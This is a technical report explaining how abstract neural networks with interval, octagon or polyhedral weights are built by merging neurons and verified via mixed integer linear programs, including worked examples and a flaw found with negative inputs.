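# Verifying interval neural networks, and extending the methods to octagon and polyhedral weights

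## What is an abstract neural network, and what does it mean to verify one?

An abstract neural network is a neural network whose weights are sets of numbers instead of single numbers. Researchers in formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, build these networks as small substitutes for large ones. They merge neurons, widen the weights enough to cover the behavior of the original neurons, and then try to prove on the small network what would take too long to prove on the large one. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) introduced the construction for weights that range over intervals. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) extended it to sets of weights in which the value of one weight limits the values of others.

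### Networks, and what one can prove about them

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Each weight belongs to an edge from a source neuron in one layer to a target neuron in the next. Weights with the same target form a row of A, and weights with the same source form a column. The activation function here is almost always the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

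Bollig gives two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. In the first, the hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives exactly the maximum of x1 and x2. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to roughly approximate the maximum, but we can't tell from three inputs how far it is from the maximum on others. Verifying a network means trying to settle such a question for every input in a region at once.

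For most networks, nobody can write down the full specification. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that we train networks to recognise cats because no one has a mathematical definition of a cat picture. But people can write down partial properties. One is robustness, which means that a small change to an image does not change its label. Another is safety. For example, a collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn if an intruding aircraft approaches from the left.

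Properties like these require that no input in a set I leads to an output in an unsafe set U. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the problem of deciding whether some input in I leads to an output in U, where linear inequalities describe both sets. The property holds if the answer is no. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal instead work on output range analysis, which computes a lower and an upper bound on each output neuron over all inputs in I. If the box formed by these bounds does not intersect U, the property holds. If it does, the property may still hold, because the box can contain combinations of outputs that never occur together.

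Both tasks are computationally hard. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of that proof and repaired them. They also trace the difficulty to the number of ways to choose between the two linear pieces of each ReLU neuron, which can double with every neuron. Once these choices are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The whole problem therefore becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a constant.

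Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a matching coNP-hardness result for two-layer networks (coNP because the question there is whether the property holds, not whether a violation exists). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, even with convex input and target sets. These are worst-case results, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. Still, reducing the number of neurons would be useful, since the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, a standard test case, has 300, and a modern image-recognition network has tens of thousands, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur.

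### Merging neurons

Merging replaces a group of neurons in one layer with a single neuron. Each new edge connects two such groups and needs a weight. The obvious choice is the hull of the old weights between those groups, which is the interval from the smallest to the largest.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal show with a small network that this is wrong. One input feeds two hidden neurons, both hidden neurons feed one output, and every weight is 1. On the input 1, each hidden neuron takes the value 1 and the output is 2. Merging the two hidden neurons gives a chain of two edges, each with weight 1, because the hull of 1 and 1 is 1. On the input 1, the merged network returns only 1. Since its possible outputs don't include the true output, 2, a proof about the merged network would guarantee nothing about the original.

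What went missing is a summand. Two neurons used to contribute to the output and now only one does. The remedy is to multiply the hull by the number of neurons in the source group:

new interval = [ n · smallest weight, n · largest weight ], where n is the size of the source group.

In the small network, the second edge gets the weight 2 and the output is again 2. The weight does not depend on the size of the target group, because a merged target neuron stands for any one of the neurons it replaces. Its incoming weights therefore only need to cover those of each neuron in the group. A merged source neuron, however, must supply the sum of what its group supplied.

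A second example from the same paper has two source neurons and two target neurons, with weights 7 and 10 into the first target and 8 and 11 into the second. Merging the sources turns these into [14, 20] and [16, 22]. Merging the targets then takes the hull of those two intervals, [14, 22], which the formula also gives in one step. A merged bias is the hull of the original biases, without a factor, since a bias has no source. The input and output layers stay unmerged, so the small network accepts the same inputs and has the same output neurons as the large one.

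The factor of n appears because the merged neuron carries the average of the source neurons' values, not their sum. Suppose the n source neurons have values v1, …, vn and weights w1, …, wn. We need a single weight w that, multiplied by the average value, gives w1v1 + … + wnvn. With values 1 and 3 and weights 7 and 10, the sum is 37 and the average is 2, so w = 18.5. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that such a w always lies between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest, which are 14 and 20 here. The proof requires non-negative values, which ReLU guarantees but some other activation functions do not.

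### An example with three outputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur use a network that is hardly bigger but shows a good deal more:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h1, y3 = h2

The output neurons apply no ReLU. Merging h1 and h2 into one neuron h gives

h = ReLU([−1, 1] · x)

y1 = 2h, y2 = [0, 2] · h, y3 = [0, 2] · h

The edge from x to h gets [−1, 1], the hull of the weights 1 and −1, with no scaling because its source group contains only x. The source group for the edges out of h contains two nodes, so the hulls of their weights are multiplied by 2. Both weights into y1 were 1, so that edge gets exactly 2. The weights into y2 were 1 and 0, and those into y3 were 0 and 1, so each of these edges gets [0, 2].

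On the input x = 1, the original network returns (1, 1, 0). The merged network can return the same output if we choose 0.5 from the first interval, which gives h = 0.5, and then the weights 2, 2 and 0. On x = −1, the original returns (1, 0, 1), and the merged network can match it with −0.5 from the first interval and then the weights 2, 0 and 2. The first set of choices works for all positive inputs and the second for all negative inputs. At zero, both networks return zero.

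But the merged network also allows other choices of weights. With x = 1, weight 1 on the first edge and weight 2 on all the others, it returns (2, 2, 2). The original network cannot return this output, because one of its y2 and y3 is always zero and the two always add up to y1. Suppose the inputs range from −1 to 1 and an output is unsafe when y2 + y3 is at least 3. That sum never exceeds 1 in the original network but can reach 4 in the merged one. A verifier working on the merged network would therefore find a spurious counterexample, which is a violation that the original does not have.

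Part of this slack comes from treating the two weights [0, 2] as unrelated. Before merging, h1 had the column of weights (1, 1, 0) and h2 had (1, 0, 1). Scaled by two, these become (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). The last two entries of each column add up to 2, but the intervals allow any sum from 0 to 4.

### Three kinds of weight set

An abstract domain is a family of sets that a computer can store and work with, together with a rule that takes any given set and picks a member of the family containing it. Sotoudeh and Thakur replace each weight matrix with a member of such a family. An m × n matrix is a point in mn-dimensional space, with one dimension for each weight, and the weight set is a region of that space. Three families matter here.

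In an interval network, each weight and bias can take any value in its own interval, regardless of the others, so the region of allowed values is a box.

An octagon network has bounds on single weights and on the sum and difference of any two weights in the same matrix, for example w2 + w3 ≤ 2 or w1 − w4 ≤ 6. The name comes from the case of two weights, where the allowed weights form a region with at most eight sides.

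A polyhedral network allows any linear inequality, with any coefficients and any number of weights from the matrix.

In all three, each layer has its own constraints, so a weight in one layer does not restrict a weight in another.

The merging rule carries over as well. For convex families, and all three are convex, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that it is enough to pick one source and one target from each group in every possible way, scale the columns by the sizes of the source groups, and cover the resulting matrices. Their example is the matrix with rows (1, −2, 3), (4, −5, 6) and (7, −8, 9). Merging the first two sources, and the first and third targets, leaves a matrix with two rows and two columns, for which there are four candidates:

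| Source and target picked from the merged groups | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First source, first target | (2, 3) | (8, 6) |
| Second source, first target | (−4, 3) | (−10, 6) |
| First source, third target | (14, 9) | (8, 6) |
| Second source, third target | (−16, 9) | (−10, 6) |

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's formula gives an interval network whose top-left entry ranges over [−16, 14] and whose bottom-left entry ranges over [−10, 8]. These intervals also allow a matrix with 14 in the top left and −10 in the bottom left, a difference of 24, although the two entries differ by exactly 6 in all four candidates. An octagon can limit the difference to at most 6, which excludes this matrix.

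### What an abstract network computes

Picking one matrix from each weight set of an abstract network gives an ordinary network, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call an instantiation. They define the abstract network's output on an input as the set of outputs of all its instantiations on that input.

One of their examples has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The weights into the first hidden neuron lie in [−1, 1] and [0, 2], the weights into the second lie in [−3, −2] and [1, 2], and both weights into the single output lie in [0, 1]. On the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron can take any value from 0 to 3. The second receives at most −2 + 2 = 0, so its value is always 0. The output is therefore the interval [0, 3].

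The small network over-approximates the large one if, for every input, the large network's output is in this set. The matching instantiation can differ between inputs. In the example above, positive inputs needed the weight 0.5 and negative inputs needed −0.5.

Networks with interval weights predate this use. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite examples from 1998, 2000 and 2004, generally built to represent uncertainty rather than to speed up the analysis of a larger network. Those networks compute their outputs with interval arithmetic, which gives each neuron an interval of values calculated from the previous layer's intervals as if they were independent. This is a looser meaning than the one based on instantiations. For the merged three-output network at x = 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for h and then [0, 2] for each output, so the triple (0, 2, 2) counts as possible. No instantiation produces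 it, because y1 = 0 forces h = 0, which makes the other outputs 0 too.

The difference can affect even the range of a single output. If a further neuron computes y1 − y2, its values over all instantiations run from 0 to 2, since y2 is never larger than y1, while interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic takes little computation and its bounds contain every possible value, so a verifier may well use it to estimate what an abstract network can do, but the instantiations define what the network can actually do.

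### Sets of values and sets of weights

The well-known verifiers AI2 and DeepPoly also use abstract domains such as intervals and polyhedra, but to describe the values that neurons take as the input varies. The weights remain ordinary numbers, and the network keeps all its neurons. The verifier starts with a set of inputs, computes a set that contains every possible value of the first layer, and repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the output.

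Albarghouthi's textbook illustrates how this method loses precision with a network that copies a non-negative input x to two outputs. For inputs from 0 to 1, the true outputs are the pairs (x, x), which form a diagonal line, but intervals can only describe the full square around it. Zonotopes, which are regions built by stretching a centre point along one or more directions, can describe the line itself because stretching along a single direction can change both coordinates together.

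Both uses involve the same shapes but apply them to different quantities. DeepPoly uses polyhedra to restrict the values of neurons, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's construction uses them to restrict the entries of a weight matrix. A program that handles polyhedra over neuron values therefore won't necessarily accept a network with polyhedral weights. The two uses can be combined, as Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal suggest when they list abstract interpretation (the general name for pushing such sets through a computation) as one way to analyse the interval network that merging produces.

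### The problem to solve

An abstract network has a weight set and a bias set for each layer. Verifying it for an input set I and an unsafe set U means deciding whether we can choose one matrix and one bias vector from each layer's sets so that the resulting ordinary network maps some input in I to an output in U.

If no such combination exists, every instantiation is safe, and so is the original network if the abstract network over-approximates it. If one exists, the verifier can run the input it found through the original network. The violation is confirmed if the output is unsafe. Otherwise, this counterexample was spurious, but the original network may still have a violation at another input.

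An ordinary network is an abstract network whose weight sets each contain a single matrix, so verifying an abstract network is at least as hard as verifying an ordinary one with the same number of neurons. A verifier for an ordinary network searches over inputs with the weights fixed, but a verifier for an abstract network must also search over weights, so its constraints contain products of two unknowns, a weight and a neuron value. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal remove these products for interval networks and obtain a mixed integer linear program (linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1), which standard solvers accept. Sotoudeh and Thakur define octagon and polyhedral networks and show how to build them, but give no procedure for deciding whether such a network can reach an unsafe output.

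## When does a proof about the abstract network hold for the original?

A proof about an abstract network holds for the original if the abstract network over-approximates it, meaning that for every input some instantiation returns exactly what the original returns. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that merging guarantees this if the activation function f meets two conditions. Its output must never be negative, and it must have what they call the weakened intermediate value property: for any numbers a1 ≤ a2 ≤ … ≤ an, there is a number b between a1 and an such that

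f(b) = ( f(a1) + … + f(an) ) / n.

Every continuous function has this property, because it takes every value between its smallest and largest outputs, and the mean is one of them. Some discontinuous functions have it too. Sotoudeh and Thakur construct one that takes every rational value in every interval and no irrational values. It has the property because a mean of rational numbers is rational. For the activation functions people use, though, the property more or less amounts to continuity.

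ReLU meets both conditions, and so does the sigmoid function, which is continuous and stays between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent can be negative, since it ranges from −1 to 1, and so can leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

The theorem requires non-negative outputs throughout the network, but the proof uses this assumption only for groups of two or more neurons. Negative inputs and outputs are therefore allowed as long as the input and output layers stay unmerged.

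### How the proof works

The proof follows one input through both networks and shows that each merged neuron can have the mean of its group's values as its own value. In the earlier example, the weights are 7 and 10 into one target and 8 and 11 into the other. If the sources have the values 1 and 3, the targets receive 37 and 41, and the merged source has the value 2.

To get the same sums from this neuron, we mix the two columns of weights in proportion to the values of their neurons. The first neuron supplies a quarter of the group's total value and the second supplies three quarters, so the mixed column is

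¼ · (7, 8) + ¾ · (10, 11) = (9.25, 10.25).

Multiplying by the group size gives (18.5, 20.5), and multiplying this by the mean value 2 gives (37, 41), as required. This works for any non-negative values because the group size times the mean is the group's total, and multiplying that total by a neuron's share gives the neuron's own value. If all the values are zero, the shares are undefined, but the group then contributes nothing, so any mixture works.

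Next we merge the targets. ReLU leaves 37 and 41 unchanged, so the merged target should output their mean, 39. Its input must therefore be a number that ReLU turns into 39, and the weakened intermediate value property guarantees that such a number exists between the smallest and largest sums. Because it lies between them, we can reach it by mixing the rows that produced those two sums. Here an equal mixture gives the weight 19.5, and 19.5 · 2 = 39.

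Finding the right mixture takes more care when ReLU replaces some of the sums with zero. In the three-output example at x = 1, h1 and h2 receive 1 and −1 and output 1 and 0. The mean of the sums they receive is 0, but the mean of their outputs is 0.5. The merged neuron must receive 0.5, so we take three quarters of the weight 1 and one quarter of the weight −1. In the next layer, h1 accounts for all of the group's value and h2 for none, so the mixed column is h1's column, (1, 1, 0), which scales to (2, 2, 0). Multiplying by the merged neuron's output of 0.5 gives (1, 1, 0), the output of the original network.

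Sotoudeh and Thakur repeat this argument for each layer, so the means of one layer always lead to the means of the next. An unmerged neuron is a group of one, so its mean is its own value. The two networks therefore start from the same input and end with the same output.

Their definition of a layer has no bias, but we can treat a bias as the weight of an edge from an extra neuron whose value is always 1. If this neuron stays unmerged, its group size is 1, which agrees with Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's rule that merged biases need no scaling.

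### Why the proof covers octagons and polyhedra

The proof assumes only that a weight set, whatever its shape, contains every matrix we can obtain by mixing columns and rows within their groups and then scaling the columns. Intervals, octagons and polyhedra are all convex, so a set from any of these families that contains the finitely many unmixed choices also contains their mixtures. The theorem therefore already establishes soundness for octagon and polyhedral networks.

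Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's earlier proof covers only intervals and ReLU, and it treats each edge separately. In the example above, their argument also leads to the weights 18.5 and 20.5, but it only shows that the first lies in [14, 20] and the second in [16, 22]. This is enough for an interval network, which allows every combination of weights from its intervals. An octagon, however, might allow each weight but not both together. Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof shows that the octagon does allow both together, because both weights come from the same mixture of columns, a quarter of one and three quarters of the other.

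Convexity does matter if we only cover the unmixed choices. Suppose the weight set for the edge from x to h contained only the original weights, 1 and −1, and not the numbers between them. At x = 1, the merged neuron could then output only 1 or 0, so y1 = 2h would be 2 or 0, when the correct value is 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur use this case to show that non-convex families need another way of computing the weight set.

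### Activation functions for which merging fails

The two conditions are also nearly necessary. Merging still works if the outputs are never positive, because each neuron's share of the group's total then lies between 0 and 1. But if an activation function has both positive and negative outputs, or lacks the weakened intermediate value property, merging is unsound for some network. The three-output example shows how.

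Suppose the hidden neurons apply a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers. At x = 1, h1 is 1 and h2 is −0.5, so the original output is (0.5, 1, −0.5). The merged network still has the weight 2 into y1 and weights from [0, 2] into y2 and y3. None of these weights is negative, so each output is zero or has the same sign as h. The original output has both positive and negative entries, so no instantiation of the merged network can produce it.

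The group's values sum to 0.5, with h1 contributing 1 and h2 contributing −0.5, so their shares are 2 and −1. These shares give the scaled column (2, 4, −2), which produces the right output when multiplied by the mean, 0.25. But the proof breaks down because 4 and −2 are outside the interval [0, 2]. If the values cancel exactly, as 1 and −1 do, the mean is zero, and no weight can turn it into a non-zero contribution.

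Sotoudeh and Thakur generalise this to every activation function with both positive and negative outputs. They build a network with two hidden neurons, each copied to its own output, and choose the input weights so that the two outputs have opposite signs at input 1. Merging the hidden neurons gives weights from [0, 2] into both outputs, so the outputs can no longer have opposite signs. Octagons and polyhedra cannot help, because they only remove instantiations from the interval network, which does not contain the correct one.

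A jump in the activation function causes a different problem. One example is the threshold function that returns its input if the input is at least 1 and returns 0 otherwise. At x = 1, the original network returns (1, 1, 0), as it did with ReLU. But the merged neuron receives a number between −1 and 1, which the threshold function turns into 0 unless it is exactly 1. So h is either 0 or 1, and y1 is either 0 or 2, never the correct value of 1.

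The general version of this counterexample also explains why the weakened intermediate value property involves a mean. Let one input feed n hidden neurons with weights a1, …, an, and let the output sum their values. At input 1, the original network returns f(a1) + … + f(an), and the merged network returns n · f(b) for some b between the smallest and largest weight. The two agree only if f(b) is the mean of f(a1), …, f(an).

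### Repairing these cases

Negative activations have a fairly simple remedy if we know a lower bound on them. Sotoudeh and Thakur add the size of this bound to every hidden neuron's output, so that it becomes non-negative, and subtract the effect again through the biases of the next layer. If C is the lower bound, the new activation function is

f′(x) = max( f(x) + |C|, 0 ).

For the leaky ReLU network with inputs between −1 and 1, no hidden neuron goes below −0.5, so C = −0.5. Raising both neurons by 0.5 adds 1 to y1, which receives both, and 0.5 to each of y2 and y3. Output biases of −1, −0.5 and −0.5 cancel these increases. At x = 1, the shifted hidden neurons are 1.5 and 0, and the outputs are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, as they were before the shift.

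Merging now works. The merged neuron reaches 0.75, the mean of 1.5 and 0, with the weight 0.25 from [−1, 1]. The output weights 2, 2 and 0 then give (1.5, 1.5, 0), and adding the biases gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), which was impossible without the shift.

The shifted network only agrees with the original where the lower bound holds. At x = 3, h2 is −1.5 in the original, which is below the assumed bound, so the shifted value is −1 and the maximum replaces it with 0. The shifted network then returns y1 = 2.5 instead of the correct 1.5. A proof about the shifted network therefore only covers the input region for which someone computed the bound. The hyperbolic tangent doesn't have this restriction, since it never goes below −1.

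Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the bound need not be tight. A loose bound preserves soundness but reduces precision. At x = 1, for example, the correct value of y2 is 1. With C = −0.5, the merged interval network allows y2 to range from −0.5 to 2.5. With C = −10, the merged neuron can be as large as 11, its weight into y2 still ranges from 0 to 2, and the bias is −10, so y2 can range from −10 to 12. A loose bound could easily make the merged network too imprecise to prove anything.

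For activation functions with jumps, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest allowing any output between the values on either side of the jump. They replace the threshold function with one that may return any number from 0 to 1 when its input is exactly 1, and otherwise behaves as before. The merged neuron can then receive 1 and output 0.5, so the weights 2, 2 and 0 again give (1, 1, 0). An instantiation now involves choosing activation outputs as well as weights, so a verifier has to consider both.

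### What a verdict on the abstract network tells us

A safety proof for the abstract network carries over to the original if safety of the abstract network implies safety of the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write this as a rule whose two premises are this implication and the safety of the abstract network. They propose that verifiers output a separate proof of each premise for an independent program to check, since even a verifier with a sound algorithm may have bugs in its code.

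Their design, which they have not yet implemented, uses a different merging method that removes neurons and turns the next layer's biases into intervals. For the interval networks discussed here, checking the first premise should be easier than checking the second. The program would have to confirm that the activation function meets the conditions and compare the biases. It would also have to find the smallest and largest weight between each pair of groups, multiply each by the source group's size, and compare the results with the abstract network's interval.

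A safety proof is still valid if the verifier allows for outputs that no instantiation of the abstract network produces, but the verifier must account for every instantiation. For example, if we set every weight in the merged three-output network to the midpoint of its interval, the first weight and all the outputs are 0. This instantiation satisfies y1 ≤ 0.5 for every input, but the original network violates this bound at x = 1.

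A violation in the abstract network does not imply one in the original. For example, the property that y1 ≤ 1.5 for all inputs from 0 to 1 holds for the original ReLU network, where y1 equals x on this range. In the merged network, choosing the weight 1 at x = 1 gives h = 1 and y1 = 2, so the property fails. Octagon or polyhedral weights can exclude the impossible output (2, 2, 2) that intervals allow here, but the property still fails because the first layer's only weight ranges over [−1, 1] in all three families and the weight into y1 is always 2.

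Whether this imprecision matters depends on the property. The merged network is precise enough to prove that y1 ≤ 2 on this range, but not to prove any bound between 1 and 2. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) give a similar example in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, where the original network returns 3 on some input and the abstract one returns 5. The abstract network may still be enough to prove that the output never exceeds 10. If the property is instead a bound of 4, the verifier will report a violation at this input even if the original network has none.

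Their algorithm runs the original network on each reported input to check whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the counterexample is spurious, but the property may still be false. Suppose the property is that y1 ≤ 0.9 for inputs from 0 to 1, and the verifier reports x = 0.5, where the merged network can return y1 = 1. The original returns 0.5 there, so the counterexample is spurious, but the original violates the property at x = 1. After a spurious counterexample, the usual next step is to split some of the merged neurons and try again with the more precise network.

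## How is an interval network verified exactly?

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal verify an interval network by translating it into a mixed integer linear program (MILP) and giving the program to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX. The solver looks for the largest and smallest output values under constraints describing the network and its input region. They extend a method for ordinary ReLU networks from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018), which combines a MILP solver with a local search.

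To adapt this method to interval weights, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use an encoding with no variables for the weights. If each weight were a variable constrained to its interval, the encoding would contain products of weights and neuron values, which are not allowed in a MILP.

### Removing the weight variables

Suppose a source neuron has the value 2 and the weight on its edge can be anything from −3 to −2. The edge then contributes between −6 and −4 to the target neuron. For every non-negative source value, the smallest weight gives the smallest contribution and the largest weight gives the largest.

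A target neuron usually has several incoming edges. Let the source values be v1, …, vn, let the weights range over [l1, u1], …, [ln, un], and let the bias range over [c, d]. Because the weights are independent, we get the smallest possible sum by choosing the lower end of every interval, and the largest by choosing the upper end:

L = l1v1 + … + lnvn + c

U = u1v1 + … + unvn + d

Every sum between L and U is also possible. If we move all the weights and the bias at the same pace from their lower to their upper ends, the sum rises from L to U without skipping any number. For given source values, the possible sums are therefore exactly the interval [L, U]. The weights that appear in L and U are the ends of the weight intervals, which are constants.

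The same reasoning covers a whole layer. Each weight belongs to one target neuron, so choosing the weights for one target does not restrict the choices for another. If one target can receive anything from 1 to 3 and another anything from 0 to 5, every pair of values from those ranges is possible. A choice in one layer also cannot conflict with a choice in the next, since an input passes through each edge only once.

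### Four constraints for each neuron

ReLU turns the sum into the neuron's value z, which can be anything from ReLU(L) to ReLU(U). Linear constraints alone can't describe this, because ReLU has a bend at zero. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore give each neuron an extra variable q, which must be 0 or 1, and use a large constant M. Their constraints for one neuron are

L ≤ z

0 ≤ z

z ≤ U + M · q

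z ≤ M · (1 − q)

If q = 0, the third constraint becomes z ≤ U. The fourth becomes z ≤ M, which has no effect if M is large enough. The neuron can then take any non-negative value from L to U.

If q = 1, the fourth constraint becomes z ≤ 0, which together with the second makes z = 0. The third becomes 0 ≤ U + M, which again has no effect if M is large enough. The first becomes L ≤ 0, so q can be 1 only if some choice of weights makes the sum zero or negative.

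For example, if L = −2 and U = 3, then q = 0 allows every value of z from 0 to 3, and q = 1 allows only 0, which is already included. If L = 1 and U = 3, q = 1 is impossible because z would have to be both 0 and at least 1, so z lies between 1 and 3. If L = −4 and U = −1, q = 0 is impossible because z would have to be both non-negative and at most −1, so z must be 0. In each case, the allowed values of z are those that ReLU produces from inputs in [L, U].

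M is large enough if, for every input in the region, no neuron receives a sum whose absolute value exceeds M. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal estimate M from a box around the input region, the sizes of the biases and the norms of the weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the same estimate for the lower bound they need to shift activation functions that take negative values.

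Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also apply ReLU to the output neurons. Without ReLU, an output neuron needs only the constraint L ≤ y ≤ U, with no 0/1 variable. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) leaves ReLU off the output layer when it uses the encoding to check whether a classifier's decision stays the same under small changes to its weights.

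The complete program combines these constraints for every neuron with linear constraints that describe the input region. The solver finds the output range by minimising and maximising each output, so a network with three outputs requires six runs.

### A network with two inputs

One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's interval networks is small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons h1 and h2, and one output y, which has no ReLU. The weights into h1 range over [−1, 1] and [0, 2], those into h2 over [−3, −2] and [1, 2], and both weights into y over [0, 1]. Let both inputs range over [0, 1].

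The sum that h1 receives lies between −x1 and x1 + 2x2, and the sum that h2 receives lies between −3x1 + x2 and −2x1 + 2x2. Neither sum can exceed 3 in absolute value. In fact, h1 is at most 3 and h2 at most 2, so y is at most 5, and M = 5 is large enough for the whole network. The constraints are

−x1 ≤ h1, 0 ≤ h1, h1 ≤ x1 + 2x2 + 5q1, h1 ≤ 5(1 − q1)

−3x1 + x2 ≤ h2, 0 ≤ h2, h2 ≤ −2x1 + 2x2 + 5q2, h2 ≤ 5(1 − q2)

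0 ≤ y ≤ h1 + h2

There are four ways to set q1 and q2, and each of them leaves an ordinary linear program:

| q1 | q2 | Upper limit on y | Largest value of y | Input where y reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4x2 − x1 | 4 | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | x1 + 2x2 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 2x2 − 2x1 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1), among others |

The largest possible output is therefore 4. The smallest is 0, because both output weights can be 0, so the exact output range is [0, 4]. The output reaches 4 at the input (0, 1) when the weight from x2 into each hidden neuron is 2 and the weight from each hidden neuron into y is 1. The quick estimate of 5 was too high because it combined h1 = 3, which requires the input (1, 1), with h2 = 2, which requires (0, 1).

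The method is unsound if M is too small. With M = 1 in this network, the fourth constraint prevents h1 and h2 from exceeding 1, so the solver would report a maximum of 2 and wrongly prove that y never exceeds 2.

A value of M that is too large leaves the answer correct but makes it harder to find. With 300 neurons, the 0/1 variables would have 2^300 possible settings, so solvers normally avoid trying them all. They first let each q be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true one. They then fix the variables one after another and skip any branch whose bound shows that it cannot improve on the best solution so far. In the example, the first bound is 7 with M = 5, but 102 with M = 100. The looser bound makes it harder to rule out branches, so the solver may have to explore many more.

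### Why the answer is exact

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the encoding describes an interval network exactly: the values of two neighbouring layers satisfy the constraints for some setting of the 0/1 variables if and only if some choice of weights and biases turns the first layer's values into the second's.

To prove one direction, we fix a choice of weights and find a q that satisfies the constraints. If the neuron's sum is non-negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so z equals the sum and lies between L and U. All four constraints then hold with q = 0. If the sum is negative, z is 0 and we set q = 1. The first constraint holds because L cannot be greater than the sum, and the third holds because M is large enough. This direction makes the method sound, since the constraints allow every value that an instantiation can produce.

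For the other direction, we start with a solution of the constraints and find weights that produce it. If q = 0, then z lies between L and U, and we can give every weight and the bias the same relative position in its interval as z has between L and U. Suppose the solver returns h1 = 1 at the input (0, 1) in the network above. Then L = 0 and U = 2, so 1 is halfway between them. The midpoints of the two weight intervals are 0 and 1, which give 0 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1. If q = 1, then z is 0 and L is at most 0, so we can choose the lower end of every interval.

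This direction makes the method complete for the interval network, at least in exact arithmetic. Every violation the solver finds occurs in an actual instantiation, and the calculation above recovers that instantiation's weights. The violation may still be spurious for the original network.

We can also use the constraints to check properties that output ranges cannot settle. For example, in the merged three-output network with inputs from 0 to 1, the solver can prove that y2 never exceeds y1 by maximising y2 − y1, whose maximum is 0. For a more complicated property, we can add the inequalities that define the unsafe set to the constraints and have the solver look for a solution.

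### Negative inputs

The argument for removing the weight variables works only when source values are never negative. ReLU guarantees this for the hidden neurons, but the network's inputs can be negative. If the source value is −2 and the weight ranges from −3 to −2, the edge contributes between 4 and 6. The smallest weight gives the largest contribution, so L and U use the wrong ends of the interval.

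Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do not state this condition. Their theorem covers every layer, including the first, but its proof derives bounds on the sum directly from bounds on the weights, and that step is valid only when the source values are non-negative. The encoding for ordinary networks does not need the condition, because both ends of each weight interval are the same number, so L equals U whatever the signs of the inputs. This may be why the problem is easy to overlook when extending that encoding to intervals.

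The three-output example shows how serious the error can be. The weight from x to the merged neuron h ranges over [−1, 1], so the constraints for h are

−x ≤ h, 0 ≤ h, h ≤ x + M · q, h ≤ M · (1 − q)

Let x range from −1 to −0.5. The first constraint then requires h to be at least 0.5. With q = 0, the third constraint requires h to be at most −0.5, and with q = 1, the fourth requires h to be at most 0. The constraints therefore have no solution, although the merged neuron can take any value from 0 to −x.

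A verifier that searches these constraints for a violation will find none, whatever the property is, so every property would count as proved. That includes the property that y1 never exceeds 0.5, which the original network violates at x = −1, where y1 = 1. This counterexample was worked out for this report from the four constraints and does not come from the literature, but anyone can check it by substituting the numbers.

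In this case a careful user might notice the problem, because the solver reports that the constraints are infeasible when it should return a maximum. For other input regions, the solver returns a wrong answer that looks normal. If x ranges from −1 to 0.25, the constraints rule out all the negative inputs. The solver then reports that h is at most 0.25 and y1 at most 0.5, with no sign that it has ignored most of the region. The bound on y1 is wrong, because the original network returns y1 = 1 at x = −1.

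With several inputs, the constraints can also admit a negative input but allow too few output values for it. For the two-input network at (1, −1), the formulas give −1 · 1 + 0 · (−1) = −1 for L and 1 · 1 + 2 · (−1) = −1 for U, so h1 must be 0. But the weights 1 and 0 give a sum of 1, and the correct interval is [−3, 1]. Since h2 is always 0 at this input, the encoding allows only an output of 0, when the output can be anything from 0 to 1.

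Later work has repeated the constraints without adding a condition. Jiang and colleagues use them for networks in which each weight and bias can move by at most δ in either direction, and they include the edges from the input layer. In their version, the interval from L to U for a neuron in the first hidden layer has the width

2δ · (1 + x1 + … + xn),

but the correct width is

2δ · (1 + |x1| + … + |xn|).

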